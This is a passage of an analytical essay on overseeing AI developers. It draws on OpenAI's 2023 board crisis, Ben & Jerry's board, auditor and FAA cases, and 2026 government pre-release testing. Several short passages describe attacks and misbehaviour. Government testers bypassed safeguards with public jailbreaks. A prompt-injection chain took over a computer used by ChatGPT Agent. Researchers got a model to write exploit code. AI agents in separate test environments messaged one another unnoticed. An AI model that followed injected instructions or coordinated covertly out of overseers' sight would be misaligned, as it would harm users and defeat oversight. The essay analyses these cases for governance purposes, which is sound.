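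More of that evidence came out in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Newsday, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever, who had set out his complaints in a 52-page document, said in court that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (*Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, The Star, 2026).

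Altman said there had been misunderstandings but denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found for OpenAI and Altman on 18 May, but it was deciding Musk's claims about the charity, not whether the directors had been right in 2023.

It remains disputed whether the directors acted for the sake of safety. Concern about safety overlaps with loss of trust in the chief executive, because part-time directors get most of their information from him. If they can't believe him, they can't oversee safety, even when no particular product alarms them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, argued that if a chief executive released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required, a board could not accept that even if the model proved safe. Schizer was assuming facts that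 Musk's side alleged. Loss of trust can also come from personal conflict, and the public evidence doesn't show how much safety concerns and personal conflict each contributed to the directors' decision.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the company an independent board to protect its social mission. Nine of the eleven directors elected their own successors, and only they could remove one of the nine. According to Fried and Reiter, the agreements gave the board primary responsibility for the company's "historical social mission" and let it stop any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance.

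For two decades, the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever then kept it open.

In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements outside the country's 1967 borders. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not easily comply because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers based on location, so leaving the settlements seemed to mean leaving Israel. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors told NBC that this was not their position.

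Critics of the decision boycotted the ice cream, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever shares. Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors went to court on 5 July, after the transfer had closed.

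They settled that December, and Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The directors sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking their public statements.

By then Unilever had announced that it would separate its ice cream business, which became the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which forced out three Ben & Jerry's directors, including the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left two directors, both linked to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).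 Mittal has since sued Unilever for defamation, alleging that it tried to intimidate her into leaving.

In August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the agreements listed all of the board's powers, and that suing on the company's behalf was not among them. The claims about missed payments survived, as did the former directors' challenge to Magnum's new rules on who may serve on the board.

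The ruling exposed a serious gap in the design. The directors had a right to object to how Unilever used the brand, but they could not ask a court to enforce that right in the company's name if Unilever ignored them. OpenAI's safety committee is in a better position because California's attorney general can sue to enforce the agreement that protects the committee's powers.

### The case against guardians

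Critics of boards like these usually predict that they will do too little, because founders, investors and staff who own shares will pressure them into giving way. Fried and Reiter argue that such boards may also do too much. They call the members "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for a social goal.

According to Fried and Reiter, profit gives ordinary directors a measure of success, and shareholders can replace those who fail. Guardians are hard to replace, and no pay scheme can reward them for achieving their open-ended mission. They can therefore harm investors without advancing the mission, and may even set it back. Fried and Reiter say this happened in both cases. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales but ended up making them permanent. OpenAI's directors wanted a safer company, but most of them left while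 Altman stayed, and safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever, later left to start competing businesses.

Overseers who choose their own successors don't always cause this problem. Fried and Reiter point out that such trustees control the Hershey chocolate company, but their job is to bring in income for a school, so they want profits, as investors do. The problem arises when a company has both outside investors and a mission that may require heavy losses. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer an arrangement that a large majority of investors can end, as Anthropic's trust agreement originally allowed.

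By their count only three companies have ever used such guardians, and Anthropic's have had no public crisis. Three cases can't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the people involved, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere. The sample also favours failures, because a quiet success leaves little trace. If Unilever did keep the Waterbury factory open because the board objected, that was a success for the guardians, but outsiders learned of it mainly because the two sides later went to court. (Fried also has a connection to the subject, which the paper discloses: he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.)

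It is hard to tell what caused the losses to Unilever's investors. Fried and Reiter report that its shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the announcement, but Unilever published disappointing results in the same week. Its chief executive's decision to retire, announced in 2022, followed a failed bid for GSK's consumer health business. Not all investors see an independent board as a threat. Some Magnum shareholders worried that the fight over the board's independence would damage the brand, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

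The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission is partly true of Ben & Jerry's directors. If they had stayed silent, the ice cream would still have been on sale in the settlements, but under a licence that a later board could have tried to end. By acting, they lost that option. In return they won promises worth at least $25 million, some still in dispute, and the name on the tubs in Israel is no longer in English.

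For OpenAI, the claim depends on what would have happened if the board had not dismissed Altman, which nobody knows. There is some evidence that safety oversight weakened afterwards. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, and OpenAI disbanded two teams working on long-term risks in 2024. But the commercial pressure behind such changes existed before the dismissal. If WilmerHale is right that the directors were not acting on safety concerns, the dismissal failed to get them a chief executive they trusted, but it was not a safety measure that backfired.

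### Bad structure or bad decisions?

OpenAI's directors made their task harder than necessary by dismissing a popular chief executive without showing employees any evidence, although Sutskever had spent a year collecting it. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons for the dismissal, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI's structure let the directors act without consulting investors, but they could still have prepared an explanation first.

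OpenAI's board may have kept its plan secret because warning Microsoft or senior managers could have let Altman organise his supporters before the vote. Ben & Jerry's board, by contrast, gave more than 17 months' notice that the licence would end, and Unilever used the time to arrange a permanent replacement. Secrecy and long notice both failed, so better timing alone would probably not have saved either board.

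Ben & Jerry's directors also used a power that the company's owner could plausibly say they didn't have, in a dispute where many customers and state governments were certain to object. Fried and Reiter argue that the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability, fair trade and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that its charter called the mission "nonpartisan". The directors could reply that the agreements let the mission evolve.

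Neither decision closely resembles a veto over one AI model. When a board dismisses a chief executive, everyone in the company has to take sides at once, and the person dismissed can lead the opposition. A committee that delays a release for a month leaves managers in their jobs and the company intact. It can lift the delay when it gets the test results it wanted, and it can act in private, so managers can give way without public embarrassment. The two formal delays by OpenAI's safety committee apparently caused no revolt.

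The difference shrinks as the delay gets longer. Fried and Reiter note that engineers could take an abandoned project to another company or start their own. They would have to leave the model behind, but they could take much of the knowledge needed to build another. If a company openly defied its committee's veto, the nonprofit's board would have to back down or replace the managers responsible, which would return it to the position of November 2023. Anthropic's trustees would face that problem sooner, since they can stop a release only through the directors they choose.

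### The power to leave

In 2023 OpenAI's board had legal control of the company, but it could not make employees stay. An employee who quits alone gives up a job and perhaps some valuable shares, and the company carries on. If nearly everyone leaves together for guaranteed jobs, each person risks much less, and those who stay may be left with worthless shares. Microsoft's job offer therefore made the employees' threat to leave credible in Schelling's sense, because they would have lost little by carrying it out.

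The directors' only answer was that they were willing to see OpenAI destroyed. This threat was weak because the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power. The nonprofit's board would have had no authority over them there, so even a director who cared only about safety had good reason to give in.

Unilever could override the board without a staff revolt because it owned the business and appointed the person who ran it. Pension funds and customers gave it a strong reason to do so. Because it controlled operations, it could transfer the Israeli business first and argue afterwards about whether it had the right.

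In the earlier model, *k* measures how hard it is for a company to escape a limit. Judging by OpenAI's legal documents, *k* would have seemed very high in 2022, because investors had no vote and nobody could outvote the directors. Yet the company's managers and staff escaped the board's control in four days without amending those documents. Microsoft may have invested on these terms because it accepted the mission, but it may equally have expected the board never to act, or to back down if it did.

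Overseers can reduce this weakness in advance by collecting evidence they can publish, making sure some senior staff would stay and run the company, and securing the right to go to court. They cannot remove it, because no contract can force hundreds of researchers to stay at a company they want to leave. In 2023 one investor was ready to hire them all within a day, and by 2026 several rivals could afford to make the same offer.

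## Why overseers with a veto often defer

The directors of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's at least used their powers. An overseer can also keep its powers for years and approve nearly everything that managers propose. Even an honest and courageous overseer may do this, because someone who knows little about a proposal often has good reason to trust those who know more.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and may themselves rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose.

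In the model, a subordinate proposes projects to a superior who holds the formal authority, as managers might to a board. The projects all look alike at first, and each side knows that some would be very bad for it. Each side decides how much effort to spend investigating, and then learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The subordinate proposes its favourite, and the superior decides.

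A superior that has learned the facts chooses whatever it prefers. A superior that has learned nothing can only approve the proposal or do nothing. Since the subordinate's favourite is usually worth something to the superior too, it approves. Suppose the superior's own favourite is worth 1 to it, and the subordinate's favourite is worth α on average. If the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the superior can expect

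E + (1 − E) × e × α,

minus the cost of its own investigation. The first term covers the cases where the superior decides for itself, and the second covers the cases where it rubber-stamps. Its legal rights are identical in both.

Suppose a committee that reviews AI models learns the facts independently in 10% of cases, and would object to 30% of proposals if it knew the facts. It then blocks only 3% of proposals, and 27 of every 30 it would have objected to go through. A stronger veto would not change this, but enough staff to learn the facts in half of all cases would raise the share of proposals it blocks to 15%.

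That 3% corresponds to *p* in the earlier model of signalling, the chance that a limit ever constrains the developer. With the numbers used there, a careless developer rejects an inescapable limit only if *p* is above 10%. It would accept this committee, because the expected cost is $0.6 billion and the benefit is $2 billion. Outsiders could infer anything about a developer from its acceptance only if the committee learned the facts in more than a third of cases.

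Deference is rational here partly because the basic model assumes that any serious proposal leaves the superior at least as well off as doing nothing. That assumption may not hold for dangerous technology. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that the result changes if one of the serious projects would do real harm. If the subordinate can prove what it knows, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until it sees evidence ruling out the harmful project.

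Suppose a good release is worth 1 to the public and 30% of proposed releases are bad. If a bad release does harm of 1, approving without information is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so an uninformed committee should approve. If a bad release does harm of 5, approving is worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the committee should refuse until the developer shows that the model is safe. An overseer who defers on catastrophic risks must therefore believe that bad releases are very rare or have another reason to defer.

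### Depending on the developer for information

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". But according to Piedmont Exedra's 2026 report on the trial, the structure also depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

Nathan Labenz, an outsider who tested GPT-4 before its release, describes the same board in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. Labenz got the impression that the board had not tried the model and did not know about its jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One tester's impression is limited evidence about a whole board, though a director could have tried the model in an afternoon.

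Managers may also tell an overseer less because it has a veto. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's keeps quiet, since a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule it. A subordinate with the final say can share what it knows without that risk. Managers may therefore tell an adviser without power about problems they would hide from a committee that could stop them.

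Honest staff can also fail to pass on a warning because they don't recognise it. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were sending each other messages, two months before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody understood the significance at the time, so a committee that relied on the team's reports would have missed it too.

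### Joining too late

Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is written. By then the student has spent years on it, and the jury has neither the time nor the knowledge to suggest a different one. An overseer who first hears about an AI model at its final review is in a similar position.

Urgency makes this worse. In another version of the model, the superior can keep investigating a proposal, but the product earns nothing until it launches and will be obsolete by a known date. Ignoring interest, the superior should continue as long as

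chance of learning the facts per week × (1 − α) × weeks left > α.

The left side is the expected gain from another week's investigation, and the right side is the loss from a week's delay. Suppose the chance is 10% a week and α is 0.7. The superior then keeps checking only while the product has more than about 23 weeks left. It would check a product with a life of 26 weeks for less than three weeks, and approve one with a life of 20 weeks without checking. These numbers are invented, but developers replace their best models within months, and the inequality implies hasty reviews in such a business even when everyone is sincere. An overseer that counted possible harm as well as lost revenue would wait longer.

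Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a subordinate with a project the superior would dislike might submit it late, when there is less time to check it. A superior who understood this would give late proposals more attention than usual, but an overseer facing an imminent launch date is under pressure to give them less.

### The joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint body for reviewing new models, the Deployment Safety Board, well before the arrangements described earlier. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

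Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a less flattering account in a 2024 *New York Times* article that NZ Herald republished. He said the company's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests through reports of strange behaviour.

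Microsoft denied this at the time. Its spokesman said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product before its launch in early 2023. Microsoft reportedly withdrew the denial soon afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, supports Kokotajlo's claim that the approval was missing and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's own directors about it. It also says Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the board had approved only one of them.

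Evidence from outside the companies shows that Microsoft tested some chatbot in India and that it behaved badly. In 2023, Semafor found that a user there had complained on a Microsoft forum of being called "irrelevant and doomed". The customer service representative who replied seemed not to know what the complaint was about.

Kokotajlo was reporting what others had said, and may not have known everything the board did. But if the account is right, the joint board failed twice, first when Microsoft went around it and again when it accepted the result. Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why the board accepted it. A superior who would have to reverse a project already under way acts only if the project is bad enough to justify the trouble of reversing it. A board can therefore tolerate a running test that it might have refused in advance, even though its opinion of the risk hasn't changed.

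### Who chooses the overseer, and who pays

The best evidence on appointment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its licence.

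The regulator could close a plant that broke the rules, but it considered the audits too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. The price of an audit report supported its suspicion. Auditors and people at the plants said one could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), less than taking the readings would usually cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for audit by private firms, and randomly put half of them under new rules:

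- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and drew little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. This change did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully for the plants that had not chosen them.

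The plants' average pollution also fell by a moderate 0.21 standard deviations, mostly among the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. Auditors had no power to close plants themselves, but their honesty mattered because it let the regulator use the power it already had.

The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. Pollution is also easier to audit than the safety of an AI model. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Random repeat checks would work best for the reproducible parts of a safety review, such as a developer's test scores.

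### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one of the strongest vetoes of any regulator, because airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until it certifies the design. It has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking for it. By the time it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees were involved in this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. Boeing chose these employees, paid them and managed their careers.

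Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software much more powerful in 2016, late in the aircraft's development. The US transportation department's inspector general later found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but its key certification engineers did not. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

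In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees doing the FAA's work, and congressional investigators later obtained the results. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The case has no control group, so it supports a weaker conclusion than the trial in Gujarat. American aviation had become extremely safe while the FAA was delegating this kind of work, and a regulator that did all of it itself would need thousands more engineers. The FAA's own staff might also have missed the flaw. But the FAA could not properly judge a change that its key engineers had not heard of, even though it had the legal power to refuse the aircraft. After the second crash, Chinese and European regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The FAA said it was waiting for data linking the two accidents.

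Congress changed the arrangement in 2020. Manufacturers may still use their own employees, but the FAA must approve the individuals, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them.

### Part-time members without staff

Aghion and Tirole find that a superior responsible for too many subordinates learns less about each and approves projects it would have rejected with more information. This can benefit an ordinary company, because employees work harder on ideas when they expect less interference. A safety committee gains little from encouraging more ambitious proposals, so a heavy workload mostly makes its oversight worse.

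Having more members helps only if they investigate separately. If five members each have an independent 10% chance of learning the facts, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If all five read the same briefing from the company, the chance stays at 10%. OpenAI's committee is probably closer to this second case, since it has no publicly known staff. Members may also do less because they expect their colleagues to have read the documents, a problem that Aghion and Tirole identify among several owners who share a company's profits.

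### Fear of retaliation or irrelevance

Even an overseer that knows the facts may defer because it expects a veto to hurt its own position. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days, and anyone who joins such a board now knows this. An auditor who gives a client a failing report may lose that client, and an employee who delays an aircraft may miss a promotion.

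An overseer can also have respectable reasons not to use its veto. Suppose it expects to review 20 more models and believes that losing a fight over this one would end its influence over the rest. Approving one doubtful release then looks responsible. It may look responsible again at the next release, especially if each new model is more valuable than the last and the fight would be harder to win.

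Aghion and Tirole describe a healthier form of deference, in which a superior lets small matters pass and builds a reputation for intervening only in important ones. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the superior knows the facts and chooses not to act. Outsiders see only the approvals, so they cannot tell the two apart until something important comes up.

### A shared outlook

Overseers may approve a proposal because they agree with it. Discussing the many directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The argument for staying ahead of less careful rivals can sway even a director with no money at stake.

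Agreement also reduces the overseer's incentive to check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the benefit of learning the facts is 1 − α × e. If the developer always knows the facts (e = 1), an overseer who puts α at 0.7 gains 0.3 from learning them. An overseer who trusts the developer more and puts α at 0.95 gains only 0.05, one-sixth as much. This makes a shared outlook hard to correct, because an overseer who trusts the developer too much has little reason to investigate.

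Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try. The Gujarat trial offers some hope, since the same auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors mostly knew the true reading, or knew they had not taken one. Better incentives may do less for a director who honestly believes that a dangerous model is safe.

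### How to read an unused veto

People naturally suspect that an overseer who never blocks anything is a rubber stamp. Suppose an independent overseer would delay 20% of releases, a deferential one would delay none, and an outsider initially thinks the two are equally likely. The chance that an independent overseer would let ten releases in a row pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while a deferential one would certainly let them pass. After ten releases without a delay, the chance that the overseer is independent has fallen from 50% to about 10%.

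But a developer that expects a veto may fix the problem before the review, or never propose the release at all. Aghion and Tirole warn that measures of real authority that count how often a superior overrules people must correct for this self-censorship. The table shows that the correction matters a great deal.

| Releases that an independent overseer would visibly delay | Chance of seeing no delay in ten releases | Resulting chance that the overseer is independent |
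|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 45% |
| None, because the developer fixes every problem first | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, ten quiet releases provide no evidence. Secrecy has a similar effect to self-censorship, because outsiders can't tell an unannounced delay, like the two that OpenAI's committee formally requested, from no delay.

Developers will prefer the explanation that they fix every problem in advance, and outsiders can partly check whether it is plausible. If the overseer discovers only one problem in ten, a manager who cares only about avoiding delay will fix a problem beforehand only if a delay would cost more than ten times as much as the fix. If the overseer discovers half of all problems, the delay only has to cost more than twice as much. The explanation is therefore believable when the overseer has good information of its own, and much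 less believable when the overseer is a part-time committee that reads the company's summaries.

Even visible delays can be weak evidence that a committee is independent, because a deferential committee might also ask for short, harmless ones. If a deferential committee did so in 5% of reviews, two delays in ten reviews would raise the probability of independence from 50% to about 80%. If it did so as often as an independent committee asks for serious delays, the same two delays would be no evidence of independence. OpenAI's committee has made two formal delays, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many reviews the committee conducted or how long the delays lasted.

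If drafts show that staff changed a release plan because they expected an objection, the committee has influence even if it rarely objects. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people in an organisation court. If managers try to win over a committee's members weeks before a review, they presumably think the committee could stop them.

### Designing an overseer who will say no

The Gujarat trial gives the strongest support for having someone other than the company choose and pay its checkers. An AI developer could pay into a fund run by someone else, which would randomly assign evaluators to models and repeat a random sample of their tests. The trial tested these measures together, so a developer would have to adopt all of them to copy it. Random assignment also requires several competent evaluators, but few organisations can test the most capable models.

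A committee with a veto needs full-time staff who can run their own tests and whom the company cannot dismiss. The staff should start work while the model is still in training. The review period should begin only when the committee has the complete evidence, so that managers gain nothing by submitting it late. Boeing's experience suggests that any important change to the product after the review has begun should go back to the reviewers.

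Changing the default may be the easiest improvement. If a developer can release a model unless the committee objects, an uninformed committee lets the release go ahead. Requiring the developer to supply evidence that the model is safe and get the committee's approval would mean that an uninformed committee delays the release, which gives managers a reason to inform it. This rule would sometimes hold up a harmless model, and the committee would still need enough expertise to recognise bad evidence. A penalty for concealing facts from the committee would also help, since the veto itself gives managers a reason to conceal them.

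These features also make accepting an overseer a better signal. If staff led the committee to block 15% of proposals instead of 3%, a careless developer's expected cost of accepting the committee would rise to $3 billion, more than the $2 billion benefit. A developer therefore gives better evidence of its intentions by agreeing to pay for staff it cannot control than by agreeing to grant a veto.

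## Government access and government power before release

A government can hire its own testers, whom the developer can neither choose nor dismiss, so it should be a more independent overseer than a company's own committee. Its power over a release can vary widely. Officials with access can examine a model and tell the developer what they found. Officials with a right to delay can hold up the release until they finish their tests or the developer fixes a problem, and those with a right to forbid can keep the model off the market. American and British testers have had only access. In June 2026, however, another part of the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

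### Testing by invitation

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Neither is a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in August 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to similar testing, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

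The 2024 agreements provide for access to major new models before and after release, and for feedback to the company. The government announced the agreements but didn't publish the text, so outsiders don't know how much notice a company must give or whether it can stop the testers from publishing what they find. Neither institute can fine a company for ending its agreement or for releasing a model against the testers' advice.

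Testers can't tell whether a model could help someone make a weapon if it refuses to answer, so they need a version without refusals. They test the refusals themselves by attacking the version that the public will use. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI versions without refusals and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. It said it had also switched off individual protections so that the institute could test the others separately.

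In 2024 the institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results a month later. The release was not obviously reckless, since other models had the same weakness and this one was far less capable than today's, but the testers would have had no power to block it even if they had judged it unsafe.

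Government testing has led to security fixes. In 2025 CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer, and later tested the released product. Its staff found two security flaws that looked harmless on their own. They could combine the flaws with text that tricked the agent into following an attacker's instructions, which let them take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

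OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the flaws, since they threatened its customers and took only a day to repair. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a finding that required a long delay.

A developer can also release a model first and share it with government testers later. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelling the release experimental, and gave UK AISI access only afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge on safety testing. The institute could not penalise Google for the timing, and the model stayed available.

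### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

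Developers who take part can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. Under the order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Many accounts describe this period as 30 days before public release, but the public may wait longer.

The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But under another clause, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. If officials asked for 60 days, or treated the voluntary process as compulsory, a developer would need to rely on some other law to challenge them. The order therefore leaves the government's discretion largely intact.

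Just Security, a legal journal, argued that a compulsory system with no statutory basis would quickly fail in court. On the day of the signing, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (ICLE, 2026) warned that even voluntary review could become gatekeeping in practice. The government's actions ten days later tested both predictions.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

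Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others had tried to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

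At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national from using either model, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. The letter did not explain the specific danger. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If so, the ban prevented very little harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but Amazon had the original report and could have contradicted it. The government may have had other evidence,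 but it has published none.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) points out that the rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from any country.

Anthropic also may not have been exporting anything. Fable's users receive answers, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that a foreign company might train a copy of the model on enough of those answers, but that argument would probably fail because the rules already exclude finished software that people could laboriously turn back into source code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June to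 challenge the order, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

Commerce restored some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

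If that account of CAISI's view is accurate, the government's testers thought well of safeguards that another part of their department had found inadequate. But the public knows CAISI's opinion only from the company it tested. If CAISI had published its results before the release, outsiders could have used them to judge the ban.

An overseer that knows little usually approves what managers propose. Commerce knew little but did the opposite, perhaps because Anthropic and its customers bore the losses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The power to forbid a release can protect the public only if the people who use it can tell which releases are dangerous.

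### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, *Axios* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

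Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. He raised the matter in October in the legal publication Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fuller case. Conner accepts that no single step created such a system, but officials have set standards that models must meet, influenced who gets early access, and decided when the public may use them. The ban on Fable gave every other developer a reason to agree to "voluntary" requests.

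This description fits the two cases in June. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign customers, and OpenAI held back a product until officials were satisfied. It is less clear how far the description applies to later models. No licensing law makes it illegal to release a model without permission, so a developer might release one over an official's objection and win in court. Even so, in December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as the administration's current approach.

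Just Security predicts that courts would block compulsory approval, but even if that is right, it may not protect companies much. If a company agrees to a government request, courts have little to rule on. Even a company that expects to win in court would rather negotiate, because it might lose months of sales on its best model while waiting for a judgment. The government can therefore require approval in practice even though courts might not uphold its power to do so.

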